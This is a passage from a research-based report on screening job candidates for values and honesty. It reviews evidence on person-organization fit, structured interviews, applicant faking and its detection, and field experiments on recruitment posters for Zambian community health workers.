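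In the rows on timing, Arthur and colleagues counted a study as measuring fit before performance even if the gap was a single day. A bigger problem is that every job-performance study tested current staff rather than applicants, so even those that measured fit first differ from the predictive studies of integrity tests. As with integrity tests, the worst cases may already have left, which would make the true validity for applicants higher than .15. But current staff also know the organization from the inside and have less reason to fake, which would make it lower. In studies of attitudes, validity was .37 for applicants and .44 for current staff, so using current staff doesn't seem to have lowered the estimates there.

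The most encouraging result for a mission-driven employer is that fit on values, rather than personality or goals, predicted turnover with a validity of .38, based on five samples and 942 people. The credibility interval stayed above zero. For job performance, fit on values did no better than other kinds of fit (.14). Two later studies follow the same pattern. *Incremental Validity of Person-Organization Fit Over the Big Five Personality Measures* (Tsai, Chen and Chen, 2012) reports that McCulloch and Turban (2007) found that fit helped to predict which call-center workers would stay, beyond what a cognitive ability test could, but did not help to predict their overall performance. Tsai and colleagues built a measure of objective fit for high-tech professionals in Taiwan, using workplace interviews to choose the values. It predicted commitment and helpful conduct, in some cases beyond what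 a personality test could. Their study also tested current employees.

Kristof-Brown and colleagues estimated a weaker relation between fit and turnover, at .14 (10 studies, 2,157 people), and found almost no relation between fit and how long people had been with the organization (.03). Even .14 is higher than the .07 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found between integrity tests and turnover, so fit may be the better tool for an employer who mainly wants people to stay.

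Edwards and Cable (2009), in *The Value of Value Congruence*, used surveys at four organizations to test several explanations for why shared values make people content to stay. The main explanation was trust. Employees who believed that the organization shared their values trusted it and the people in it more, and those who trusted it were more satisfied and more inclined to stay. Better communication came second, and liking one's colleagues mattered less. These results concern employees' trust in their employer, but an employer that screens for trustworthiness needs to know whether it can trust the employee, who may trust the organization completely and still be careless with its secrets.

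Arthur and colleagues also checked how much of the link between fit and performance is explained by attitudes. When they controlled for satisfaction, commitment and intention to leave, the correlation fell from .15 to .06. They concluded that an employer who hires for fit may be choosing people who will be happy at work, which they considered a weak basis for rejecting anyone. They recommended that employers without supporting evidence from their own workforce use fit after hiring instead, for example to place people in suitable teams.

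### The higher estimates

A second meta-analysis from the same year is more favorable. Hoffman and Woehr (2006), in *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes*, describe the relations as weak to moderate. Tsai and colleagues report Hoffman and Woehr's estimates as .28 for task performance (the core duties of the job) and .26 for helpful conduct. Arthur and colleagues found a similar .22 for helpful conduct but only .10 for task performance.

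Arthur and colleagues also reported the two kinds of performance separately, and their figure for task performance was lower than the one for both kinds together. Mixing the two therefore doesn't explain their low figure, contrary to what Tsai and colleagues suggest. Hoffman and Woehr's estimate for task performance covers 5,712 people, while Arthur and colleagues had 2,195 for task performance and 5,377 for performance of every kind. So Hoffman and Woehr probably counted many general performance ratings as task performance, in which case the fairer comparison is between their .28 and Arthur and colleagues' .15 for performance of every kind.

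Part of the remaining gap may come from the mix of fit measures, which Hoffman and Woehr also found to be important. But the mix can't explain the whole gap, since even perceived fit reached only .21 in the other review. Arthur and colleagues also included only studies that measured fit with the organization, not with the job, the supervisor or the work group. Looser rules or a different choice of studies could have raised the estimate. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found .13 for task performance and .07 for overall performance. With two of the three reviews at .15 or below, an employer shouldn't plan on .28.

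### How interviewers judge fit

Few employers correlate rankings of values. More often, an interviewer forms an opinion of the candidate's fit by talking to them, and that opinion matters a great deal to who gets hired. In the studies that Kristof-Brown and colleagues pooled, direct ratings of an applicant's fit correlated at .50 with job offers, while fit calculated by comparing the applicant's characteristics with the organization's correlated at .03. The corresponding correlations with intention to hire were .70 and .18. Each correlation comes from eight or fewer studies, and interviewers who have already decided to hire someone may rate the fit as good for that reason. Still, if interviewers were detecting the match that the questionnaires measure, the calculated scores should predict offers much better than they do.

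People who rate fit directly also have trouble telling different kinds of fit apart. Direct ratings of fit with the organization and fit with the job correlated at .74, compared with .24 when researchers measured both objectively. A high fit rating may therefore reflect little more than the candidate making a good impression.

Tsai and colleagues cite research suggesting that interviewers differ in how they assess applicants and their own organizations, and may favor applicants with backgrounds similar to their own. QIC-WD similarly warns that supervisors and team members who take part in hiring may choose the candidate who seems most like them over the one best suited to the job.

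### Structured and unstructured interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a common standard. An employer can adopt either feature without the other.

Psychologists have known for decades that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 245 correlations from 86,311 people and estimated validities of .44 for structured interviews and .33 for unstructured ones. The estimated gap widened when Sackett and colleagues removed excessive corrections for range restriction, which lowered the estimate for unstructured interviews from .38 to .19. Structured interviews, at .42, moved to first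 place among selection methods, ahead of job knowledge tests at .40 and tests of cognitive ability. By the conversion used earlier, a candidate who scores above the median in a structured interview has a 64 percent chance of above-median job performance, compared with 56 percent for an unstructured interview.

The .42 is an average across very different interviews. SIOP, the American professional society for work psychologists, notes that structured interviews target a wide range of qualities and calls for research into which versions work well. A structured interview at the low end of the range given earlier, .18, is no more valid than the average unstructured one.

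Structured interviews have higher validity partly because they are consistent. If every candidate answers the same questions, differences in their scores depend less on the conversation each happened to have. Huffcutt, Roth and colleagues (2001), in *Identification and Meta-analytic Assessment of Psychological Constructs Measured in Employment Interviews*, found that structured interviews also tend to target qualities more closely related to job performance, which explains at least part of their higher validity. An employer who writes a fixed list of questions about values gets the consistency but may miss this second advantage, since the match between a candidate's values and the employer's has little relation to performance.

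Sackett and colleagues also conclude from their whole list that the best tools collect samples of the behavior the job requires, and that tools measuring a general trait thought to underlie that behavior do less well. A question that begins "Tell me about a time when" asks for a sample, at least secondhand, while "How much do you care about AI safety?" asks about a trait. But some candidates have no relevant past to describe. A graduate in her first job search has probably never had to choose between a deadline and a safety check, and Sackett and colleagues can't tell from existing studies whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced candidates.

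*Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence*, a commentary on their article, adds that validity depends heavily on whether a tool measures the same thing that the employer wants to predict. If that is right, a good values interview might predict candor or loyalty to the mission better than it predicts performance, but the .42 can't show this because it is a correlation with overall job performance. Researchers have built some structured interviews to predict ethical behavior. The evidence on fit is very thin. According to Arthur and colleagues, the 2001 review by Huffcutt and colleagues found signs that highly structured interviews about organizational fit are related to job performance, but this finding was based on only four studies.

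### The legal standard for fit measures

In the United States, an employer that rejects people for poor fit may have to prove that fit matters for the job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking requirement disproportionately excludes members of a protected group, such as a racial group. The employer can defend the requirement by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

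The Uniform Guidelines, issued in 1978 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment anti-discrimination law, set out how an employer can show that a hiring test is job-related. Arthur and colleagues argue that a fit measure used in hiring is a test like any other, even if only a recruiter uses it at an early stage. The employer then has to show that it predicts an outcome the guidelines accept, such as work performance, error rates, absence or length of service. The guidelines don't list job satisfaction or commitment, the outcomes that fit predicts best. Arguing that shared values make the organization as a whole more effective would not help much either, because the standard concerns what individuals do in their jobs.

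The duty arises only if the measure has a disparate impact, and hardly anyone has checked whether fit measures do. Arthur and colleagues found one study, of firefighters, in which Black and white people differed by .39 standard deviations on a fit measure, compared with 1.05 on a multiple-choice test. They saw little reason to expect groups to differ in their values. They worried more about direct ratings of fit, which can reflect an interviewer's personal preferences.

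This standard is now in dispute. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded in an opinion that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. According to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the opinion would presume that selection procedures are job-related and fault only those with "no plausible job-relatedness". Former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has allowed enforcement of the disparate-impact rules for years. The EEOC also planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date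 in January 2027.

Employers can't safely stop validating their selection tools even if the Uniform Guidelines are withdrawn. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers could still be held liable for disparate impact. In *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, Maurer (2026) quotes experts who advise employers to keep validating their selection procedures.

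A small organization would find it hard to validate a fit measure on its own staff. It would need fit scores and performance ratings for about 540 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .12, the unadjusted figure for job performance. For a correlation of .42, about 42 would be enough.

### What a values interview would need

An employer can apply the .42 validity estimate to its culture interview only if the interview has the features that distinguish structured interviews, not just the label, and asks about conduct that matters in the job.

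The first step is to fix the questions. If the organization wants people who report bad news, interviewers should ask every candidate for the role the same question, such as one about a time when she learned something her manager did not want to hear. They can then ask what she did next, what consequences she faced, and who else knew, but these follow-up questions should also be the same for everyone. An open conversation about the future of AI gives a fluent candidate more chances to impress and leaves the interviewer with nothing to compare between candidates.

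Interviewers also need anchored ratings, a scale with a written description of the answer that earns each score. The employer writes these descriptions before meeting any candidates. On the question about bad news, a candidate might get one point if she kept quiet, three if she mentioned the problem only once, and five if she persisted at some cost to herself and can name someone who would confirm it. Anchors make it possible for an honest dissenter to score five, whereas an interviewer without them is likely to give the highest score to the candidate whose opinions are closest to his own.

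Finally, at least two interviewers should score each answer separately and record their scores before discussing the candidate. Otherwise the most senior or confident interviewer may in effect decide everyone's scores. Separate scores also let the employer calculate how closely its interviewers agree across a few dozen candidates. If the correlation is close to zero, the scores depend more on the interviewer than on the candidate.

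## Experiments on faking in tests and interviews

Fixed questions and anchored ratings make interviewers more consistent, but they don't stop candidates from inventing stories to get the top rating. Candidates can also give false answers on questionnaires. Research on faking covers three easily confused questions: whether people can fake when they try, whether real applicants do, and whether faking makes scores less useful to employers.

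### Faking on instruction

To test whether people can fake a personality questionnaire, researchers ask one group to answer honestly and another to answer as if they badly wanted a job, or ask the same people to do both in turn. They report the difference between the two average scores as d, measured in standard deviations. Viswesvaran and Ones pooled such experiments in 1999 and found a d of .50 when different people gave the honest and faked answers, and .70 when the same people gave both, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021). If scores follow a bell curve, the average faker outscores 69 percent of honest respondents in the first case and 76 percent in the second.

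Some people fake much better than others. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, distinguish how much people change their answers from how well they fake. The ideal profile for a job may include only a moderate level of some traits, so always choosing the highest rating isn't enough to fake well. They asked 210 people to fake for three familiar jobs and compared the answers with profiles based on ratings by people who knew those jobs. Acquired knowledge predicted success most strongly. General mental ability and skill at reading emotions also predicted it, but less strongly.

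In *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, Tett and Simonet (2021) count dozens of studies showing that people can fake when asked to. But these volunteers risk nothing by overdoing it, and Martínez and Salgado found more faking in experiments than in real hiring.

### What real applicants do

Real applicants want the job, which gives them a reason to fake that volunteers lack. But they may also hold back because they worry that somebody will check or want to see themselves as honest. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) pooled 33 studies comparing applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (d = .45) and emotional stability (.44), but only slightly higher on openness (.13) and extraversion (.11). For some jobs, such as sales, the order of the traits by size of difference changed considerably, which suggests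 that applicants exaggerate the traits they think the job requires.

These comparisons can't rule out that people who apply for jobs are more conscientious than the comparison groups. A better method is to test the same people twice. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, did this with 448 applicants to teacher training in Austria. The applicants answered the same personality questions first in a voluntary online survey that had no bearing on admission, and later in the entrance exam. Their scores rose on all five traits. The effect size was small for agreeableness (.19) and conscientiousness (.30) but very large for emotional stability (above .90), where the average rose from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale. Conscientiousness had less room to rise, since its average in the voluntary survey was already 4.30. Some applicants may have flattered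 themselves in the voluntary survey too, in which case the study understates the faking.

The study by Weissenbacher and colleagues gives employers little help in predicting who will fake. Where it found a relation, conscientious and emotionally stable people faked more, not less as the researchers had expected and some earlier work had suggested. All the predictors together, including intelligence, age, gender and how much the applicants valued the outcome, explained at most 7 percent of the differences in faking on any trait.

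People differ in how much they fake, which average score increases don't show. For *Do applicants fake?* (2007), researchers asked people who had applied for a job to complete the same questionnaire again, this time honestly. Between 30 and 50 percent had scored significantly higher as applicants, according to *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues, 2024). In *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) cite a review of such studies that put the share of applicants who fake at roughly 30 percent, give or take 10. Extreme faking is rarer. At a ski resort in Aspen, Colorado, the researcher Joseph Rosse found it in 13 percent of 197 applicants and fewer than 1 percent of 73 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Who’s More Motivated to Fake It on a Personality Test*.

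Another approach is to ask people whether they faked, in a way that protects them if they admit it. König, Langer and colleagues (2020), in *Economic Predictors of Differences in Interview Faking Between Countries*, used the randomized response technique to question students and recent graduates in 20 countries about their latest job application. In most countries, each participant threw a die for every statement, such as "I gave false opinions." On a one or a two they marked it "true" whatever they had done, and on any other number they answered truthfully. A "true" therefore reveals nothing about the person who marked it, but researchers can still work out the share for the whole group. The die forces a third of the answers, so if a share p of the group marks "true", the share who really did it is

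(p − 1/3) / (2/3)

If 60 percent mark "true", for instance, 40 percent did it.

The American figures come from an older survey of 221 people, which used a random list of ones and zeros instead of a die. In that survey, 56 percent had exaggerated their positive attributes, 51 percent had exaggerated their skills, and 17 percent had made up information. It also found that 43 percent had given false opinions, the most worrying figure for an employer who asks about values.

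Seitz and colleagues give a lower US figure, 32 percent, for applicants who exaggerate their positive attributes, and cite a 2011 article by König and others. The 2020 article gives 56 percent for almost the same wording, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. The 56 percent figure is easier to trust because it appears next to the exact statement that people answered. But the average age in that survey was 19, so it is weak evidence about senior engineers.

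Both figures could be too low for another reason. A person who has done nothing wrong may not want to mark "true" just because of a die roll, and every such refusal lowers the estimate. König and colleagues report that a considerable number of participants in every country did not fully follow the instructions. Their estimates for outright fabrication are exactly zero in nine of the 20 countries, which is hard to believe.

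### What faking does to prediction

Researchers disagree about how much faking matters, as they do about the validity of integrity tests. Ones and Viswesvaran, two of the researchers behind the higher estimate of integrity-test validity, concluded in *The Effects of Social Desirability and Faking on Personality and Integrity Assessment* (1998) that socially desirable answering "is not much of a concern" in hiring. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, later compared personality tests taken by applicants with tests taken when little depended on the result, and found that validity was consistently higher when the stakes were low. The review *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025) takes the middle position that faking lowers validity but the scores still predict something useful.

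Even if scores still predict job performance when candidates fake, the test may no longer measure what the employer wants to know. Geiger and colleagues point out that the abilities that help people fake also help them do most jobs well. A faked personality score could then predict performance because it partly measures intelligence. This might not matter to an employer who only wants good performance, though an ability test would measure intelligence more directly. It matters more to an employer who wants honest staff, because a clever liar gets a high score on the honesty test and then does good work, which makes the test look valid.

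Weissenbacher and colleagues mention a more generous view, that applicants who adjust their answers are adapting sensibly to the situation. That may be a useful skill in a sales job, but it is more worrying when the question is whether the applicant tells the truth.

A test's validity can also stay fairly high while the employer hires the wrong people, because the correlation is calculated across all applicants but the employer hires only from the top scorers. In an invented example, ten candidates apply for a job where honesty matters. Eight answer truthfully, while E and G inflate their scores.

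| Candidate | Score if honest | Score on the test | Rank if honest | Rank on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 75 | 75 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 70 | 95 | 5 | 1 |
| F | 65 | 65 | 6 | 7 |
| G | 60 | 92 | 7 | 2 |
| H | 55 | 55 | 8 | 8 |
| I | 50 | 50 | 9 | 9 |
| J | 45 | 45 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose that honest scores would predict later conduct perfectly, which is a generous assumption. The scores on the test still correlate with conduct at .75, far higher than for any real hiring test. But an employer with two vacancies hires E and G, whose honest scores average 65. The average for all ten candidates is 67.5, so choosing two candidates at random would have been slightly better on average.

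With five vacancies, the harm is much smaller. The employer hires E, G, A, B and C, whose honest scores average 77, against 80 for the five best candidates. If the employer uses the test only to reject the three lowest scorers, faking makes no difference. Faking therefore matters most to an employer who wants the single best candidate and least to one who uses the test to reject the worst.

The amount of faking in the example is realistic. The average score rises by 5.7 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the 0.45 that the 2006 meta-analysis found for conscientiousness. An increase of that size can come from a minority who exaggerate a lot. If three applicants in ten fake and the overall average rises by 0.45, the fakers have raised their own scores by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change until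 some people reached the top of the scale.

Perfect prediction is unrealistic, though, and faking does less harm when a test predicts conduct less well. If honest scores correlated with conduct at only .30, choosing E and G over A and B would lower conduct by a little under half a standard deviation per hire. This assumes that E and G behave as well as truthful people with the same honest scores. The loss is larger if their willingness to fake carries over into their work.

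### Forced choice, warnings and faking detection

A forced-choice questionnaire prevents candidates from agreeing with every flattering statement, as they can on an ordinary questionnaire, by making them choose between statements. For example, a candidate might have to decide whether "I keep my promises" or "I stay calm in a crisis" describes her better. If both sound equally good, she has no obvious way to cheat.

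In individual studies, the benefit of the forced-choice format ranges from large to none. Martínez and Salgado mention one in which faking raised scores by .96 on an ordinary questionnaire and .26 on a forced-choice one, another in which the increases were .41 and .24, and a third in which people faked both formats to a similar degree. An early meta-analysis found increases of .40 and .58 on forced-choice questionnaires, depending on the design of the experiment. The corresponding increases on ordinary questionnaires are the .50 and .70 given above, so the forced-choice format has only a small advantage.

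Part of the variation comes from how the questionnaires are scored. On ipsative questionnaires, candidates rank all the statements in each group, and everyone's scores add up to the same total, so a candidate can score higher on one trait only by scoring lower on another. The scores show which of her traits is strongest, but not whether she is more conscientious than another applicant. Quasi-ipsative questionnaires loosen this constraint and allow comparisons between people. In the 82 samples that Martínez and Salgado pooled, faking raised conscientiousness scores by 1.27 on ipsative questionnaires and by .49 on quasi-ipsative ones, after an upward correction for measurement error. The 1.27 is remarkably high for a format meant to prevent faking, perhaps because candidates who guess that the employer wants conscientiousness will give up points on all other traits to score higher on it.

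A 2019 meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow was more favorable, with an increase of only .23 for conscientiousness. Martínez and Salgado object that more than 120,000 of its participants came from a single military study. The supposedly honest group in that study took the questionnaire alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them it was only for research. They probably faked too, in which case the small difference is weak evidence that the format reduces faking. The objection seems sound, and it leaves quasi-ipsative questionnaires as a partial remedy.

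Earlier studies suggested that warning applicants that they could be caught and disqualified reduces faking by 30 to 50 percent, though some found much less. Feeney, Goffin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment*, tested several warnings on 466 trainees of the Canadian Armed Forces, who answered a personality questionnaire as if they were applying again. The most threatening warning told them that the test contained items that could detect faking, that recruiters could call their references, and that they might have to defend individual answers to an officer. Another told them that faking would come to light later, during training. A third appealed to conscience by asking them to imagine a combat attack made worse by an intelligence officer who had faked his way into the post.

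Only the threat of immediate checks had a clear effect. Average conscientiousness was 3.58 on a five-point scale in that group and 3.77 in the group that got no warning, and the average number of extreme flattering answers was 7.9 compared with 14.2. The moral appeal (3.74) and the warning about the future (3.76) barely changed conscientiousness. The standard warning, a short notice that the military would verify answers, didn't lower conscientiousness (3.80), but that group averaged 11.3 extreme answers, not significantly more than the group given the more elaborate threat of immediate checks.

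Even this result is uncertain, because the article describes the group without a warning in one place as playing the part of applicants and in another as answering honestly. If they answered honestly, their 3.77 is the true level, and the threat would have pushed people below it, making them too modest instead of more truthful. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each warning, only 13 in all, so differences between classes could account for part of the effect. An employer who threatens to call references should call them, especially if it is hiring for honesty.

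Impression-management scales try to detect faking with statements about virtues that hardly anyone has and faults that nearly everyone has. A candidate who claims never to have been late or told a white lie looks suspicious. But Seitz and colleagues note that these scales partly measure real traits, so it is inappropriate to subtract the scale from a candidate's other scores. An unusually scrupulous person would give some of the suspicious answers truthfully, and an employer who marked her down for them would be penalizing the trait it wanted. A consulting psychologist whom the Los Angeles Times interviewed about Rosse's study thought a high faking score showed that someone wanted to make the right impression, not that they were dishonest.

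Overclaiming items ask candidates about things that don't exist. In the early 1990s, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey advertised for an electrician who had experience with the Sontag connector, an invented device. 170 applicants said they were familiar with it, and 55 of them claimed to be certified or licensed to operate it. This is stronger evidence than an impression-management score because the claims of certification must be false, though some applicants may have confused the device with a real one. The method works for knowledge and experience, but it probably wouldn't work for values, because an employer can't invent an ideal and then prove that a candidate doesn't hold it.

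Response times looked like a promising way to detect faking because a lie might take longer than the truth. Some studies did find that fakers answer more slowly, but others found that they answer faster. Seitz and Ulitzsch offer an explanation that could fit both findings. On any given item, a person may answer honestly, start from the honest answer and improve it, or ignore the truth and give the ideal answer. Improving an honest answer should take longest because it involves both steps, while giving the ideal answer may be quick. Seitz and Ulitzsch built a statistical model that estimates which strategy each person uses on each item, and applied it to 1,824 people in a job application setting. The model uses response time as one clue among several. Response times for the different strategies overlap, so an employer can't identify fakers with a simple time cutoff.

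Test authors can also write items for which the most desirable answer lies between the ends of the scale. Seitz and colleagues argue that such items make it easier to separate faking from the trait itself. They are harder to write for honesty, because most people would assume that more honesty is better.

### Deception in interviews

*A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) concludes that most applicants fake at least to some degree, although making up a story in an interview ought to be harder than ticking a box on a test.

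The most detailed figures come from Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*. They turned examples of faking from research, advice books and job seekers into an anonymous questionnaire. In one of their studies, 85 undergraduates completed it after a real job interview. Almost all admitted mild faking, such as exaggerating their responsibilities or their fit with the organization. Many also admitted conduct closer to lying: 75 percent had invented something, 64 percent had constructed stories out of other experiences, and 34 percent had borrowed other people's experiences or accomplishments. Seventy-four percent had left out something relevant.

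These percentages make faking in interviews sound worse than it probably is, because they seem to include everyone who admitted to even a little of the behavior. The serious kinds of faking averaged only 1.6 on a scale from 1 (to no extent) to 5 (to a very great extent). The respondents were also students with short work histories, who may have had more gaps in their experience to fill than experienced candidates.

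For culture interviews, the most relevant behavior is what Levashina and Campion call opinion conforming, which includes pretending to share the interviewer's views. Of the 85 students, 95 percent had done it at least a little, and its average of 2.5 was well above that of outright invention. *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, a study of ways to prevent faking in interviews, likewise counts insincerely expressing the interviewer's or organization's values as a form of ingratiation. Candidates may hardly think of this as lying, because agreeing with people is ordinary politeness and a candidate who nods when the interviewer talks about the mission has made no false statement about her past.

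Interviewers often overestimate how well they can spot lying candidates. In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, people without training or special equipment correctly judged whether others were lying about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates lie about why they want the job, and an interviewer is right 54 percent of the time about both liars and truthful candidates. The interviewer would suspect about 11 liars and 37 honest candidates. About 23 percent of those suspects would be lying, compared with 20 percent if the interviewer had picked candidates at random.

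The judges in these experiments mostly had to rely on how people looked and sounded. An employer can call a former manager or ask for a document, neither of which depends on reading faces. The judges' 54 percent accuracy is a reason for employers to put less effort into forming impressions and more into checking candidates' claims.

### Help from AI

Candidates who wanted to fake well once had to work out for themselves what the employer was looking for. Now they can paste the job description into an AI chatbot and ask for the ideal answers, or for a story that suits a likely interview question. Most of the experiments described above predate such chatbots, so their figures may understate how well candidates can fake today.

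If Geiger and colleagues are right that successful faking depends mainly on knowledge, an AI model can give that knowledge to anyone. This undermines the more reassuring explanation for why faked scores can still predict job performance, which is that clever people are the best fakers. When every candidate has the same assistant, a high score may show only that the candidate used it. Forced-choice questions also lose some of their value, because they rely on candidates being unable to tell which of two attractive statements the employer prefers. Response times become harder to interpret if candidates are copying answers from another window. Warnings may remain more effective because they target candidates' willingness to fake, which a better model doesn't directly change.

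Supervised testing on the employer's premises would stop most of this. Questionnaires completed at home are the most exposed. In a video interview, a candidate can use a model to display suggested answers to each question beside the interviewer's face. An in-person interview prevents that, but the candidate can still rehearse beforehand with a model that has access to everything the organization publishes. Well-off candidates had similar help before, and some now pay for coaching for interviews with a particular employer, such as the AI company Anthropic.

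### Questions about ideals and questions about acts

Geiger and colleagues treat faking as the product of opportunity, motivation and ability, so nobody fakes if any one of the three is zero. All three are high when an interviewer asks about ideals, because the candidate wants the job, nobody can check what she believes, and an organization with a public mission shows on its website which answer it wants. If an engineer applying to such an organization says that advanced AI could do great harm, her remark is therefore almost no evidence of her motives.

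In an experiment with 151 students in practice interviews, Levashina and Campion found that students faked less when asked about past behavior than when asked about hypothetical situations. A likely explanation is that a story about a real manager who hid a safety problem contains names and dates that somebody might check, while an answer about what a candidate would do in that situation does not.

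In the same experiment, asking follow-up questions increased faking. The follow-ups were standard prompts such as "Could you please elaborate?" Students took them as a sign that the topic mattered to the interviewer and supplied more detail, some of it untrue. A more specific question, such as who else was in the room, may still be useful because the answer can expose a false story. The experiment doesn't show that such questions reduce faking, however, and they probably work only if the candidate believes that someone will check the answer. The Canadian experiment gives some indirect support for telling candidates about checks in advance, since the threat of immediate checks was the only warning with a clear effect.

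For the engineer, that means asking who offered her the better-paid job, when, and whether the employer may contact that person. If she invented the offer, she has to involve somebody else in the lie or withdraw the claim. If the offer was real, the employer learns that she gave up money at least once, which is more than her opinions about AI could show. But it won't know whether she turned the job down because of the mission or for another reason, such as an office two hours away. Checking the stories she chose to tell won't reveal the ones she left out, so the employer also needs to ask people she didn't pick.

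## Field experiments on recruiting motivated and honest people

An employer can influence who applies before interviewing anyone, because the pay, the prestige of the job and the wording of the advertisement all affect people's decisions to apply. Economists call this self-selection. As a screening method it has an advantage over interviews, because living on a low salary is harder than claiming a good motive.

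Economists have tested self-selection in field experiments where employers advertised the same job differently in different places. Most were governments or charities hiring for villages and small towns in poor countries. The jobs had little in common with AI research, but the employers had a similar worry, that better pay or prospects would attract people who don't care what the work is for.

### Pay as a filter

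*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) sets out the standard theory. In the model, some workers get satisfaction from advancing a particular mission, but only at an organization that shares it. For example, a nurse who cares about poor patients may work hard at a charity clinic without a bonus because she values the result. The clinic can therefore rely less on financial incentives than an ordinary firm would. Workers and organizations both gain from a good match, so the model predicts that workers will seek out employers whose mission they share and be more productive there.

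The claim that low pay filters for commitment goes a step further. Suppose a job pays w, a person could earn v elsewhere, and the satisfaction of serving the mission is worth m to her in money. Ignoring the trouble of applying, she applies if

w + m > v

If everyone could earn $100,000 elsewhere, a salary of $100,000 attracts anyone who cares about the mission at all, while $80,000 attracts only people who value the mission at more than $20,000 a year. The economist Frederico Finan gave Government Executive (2013) an extreme version of this argument, in which an employer who offers one penny knows that whoever takes the job loves it.

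In reality, people's alternatives differ, and a low salary deters those with the best ones. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, show that the effect of pay on applicants' motivation depends on how motivation and earning power are related in the population. Raising pay makes the average applicant less motivated if the two are unrelated, but can make the average applicant more motivated if people with better alternatives also tend to care more about the mission. Suppose some people could earn $60,000 elsewhere and value the mission at $5,000, while others could earn $100,000 and value it at $20,000. A salary of $60,000 attracts only the first group. A salary of $85,000 attracts both, so the average applicant is more able and more committed.

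### Two recruitment posters in Zambia

In 2010 the Zambian government created a new civil-service job, the community health assistant, and set out to hire two for each of 167 rural communities. The assistants would mainly visit households, give health advice and refer people to clinics. The economist Nava Ashraf explains in the American Economic Association's *Finding the best person for the job* (2020) that the government wanted people who cared about their community because nobody could fully monitor this work. Officials worried that people who saw the job as the start of a career would care less.

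Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* with two posters, each used in a randomly chosen half of the 48 participating districts. The career poster listed jobs the assistants could move up to, such as nurse or clinical officer, and promised contact with medical experts. The community poster asked whether people wanted to serve their community and said they would learn to prevent illness among their family and neighbors. Neither poster mentioned pay, which the government hadn't yet set.

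On the day of their interviews, 1,585 applicants completed a questionnaire. To measure prosociality, the researchers asked whether applicants saw themselves still living in the community in five to ten years. Applicants also chose one of four pictures of two circles, labeled "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees. Combining the two answers helped separate people who wanted to stay because they cared about the community from those who would stay for other reasons. Local panels of five then chose whom to hire.

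| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, all interviewed applicants | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exam score, those chosen | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Aimed for a higher-ranked health job, all interviewed applicants | 25% | 19% |
| Aimed for a higher-ranked health job, those chosen | 36% | 25% |
| Prosociality, all interviewed applicants | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Prosociality, those chosen | 2.55 | 2.55 |

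The career poster attracted more able and more ambitious applicants. They were also less prosocial on average, but this difference is uncertain because chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four even if the posters had no effect on prosociality. Applicants could also easily fake their answers, and the community poster hinted at the right answers. The gap in prosociality disappeared among the applicants who were chosen.

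If the career group worked harder, it could be because the poster had attracted different people or because they were hoping for promotion. To isolate the effect of who applied, the researchers gave everyone they hired the same prospects. All recruits trained together for a year and received the same information about careers. When they arrived, each recruit divided 50 beans among cards naming possible benefits of the job. Those who had answered the career poster put 16 percent of their beans on a good future career, compared with 12 percent for the others. Almost two years later, the gap had nearly closed, at 16 and 15 percent, so any remaining difference in performance probably came from who had applied.

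Over their first 18 months, recruits from the career poster made 29 percent more household visits, or 94 more than the other group's average of 319. Their visits were just as long, and they organized nearly twice as many community meetings, though they reported working similar hours. The researchers counted visits from receipts that the assistants sent by text message and checked the counts against government records and a household survey.

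People's health also seems to have improved. According to clinic records, births at health centers rose by 30 percent and polio vaccinations by 20 percent, relative to areas with the other recruits. The share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points lower than the 21 percent in the community-poster areas, a reduction of 25 percent. That estimate is based on 582 children and is less certain than the increase in visits (the p-value is .06 or .11, depending on the method). But several independent measures showed improvement, so it is hard to argue that the ambitious recruits served their communities worse.

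They didn't leave sooner either. About 82 percent of each group were still making visits after their first year, when they could quit without a penalty. By 2019, only 5 of the original 307 assistants had applied for training for a higher-ranked job.

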